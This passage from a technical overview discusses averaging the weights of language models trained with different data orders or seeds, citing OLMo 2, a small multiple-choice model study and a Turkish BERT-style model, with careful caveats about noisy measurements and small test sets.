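A simpler procedure, closer to the original sampling argument, changes only the data order between runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that averaging three such runs matched or beat any single run on all six data mixtures tested. The final OLMo 2 language models with 7 and 13 billion weights used these averages. The 1-billion-weight model came from a single data order, according to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026).

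Small tests can miss or exaggerate such effects. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) averaged four seeds of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. The average was 0.3 points more accurate than its members, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.3, which includes both zero and the gains Jang and colleagues measured. With another training recipe, averaging pairs of seeds gained 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.7. They also found a barrier of 0.7 points between two seeds, but they took the lowest of several noisy measurements along the line between those seeds, so some of that dip would appear even without a barrier.

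*MoganBert-TR* (2026) averaged the weights of a Turkish language model's main run and a branch with a decayed learning rate. On a fill-in-the-blank test with 39 scored answers, the average scored 71.8% and the better of the two models scored 69.2%, a difference of one answer. On a broader Turkish benchmark, the average ranked fifth of six models.
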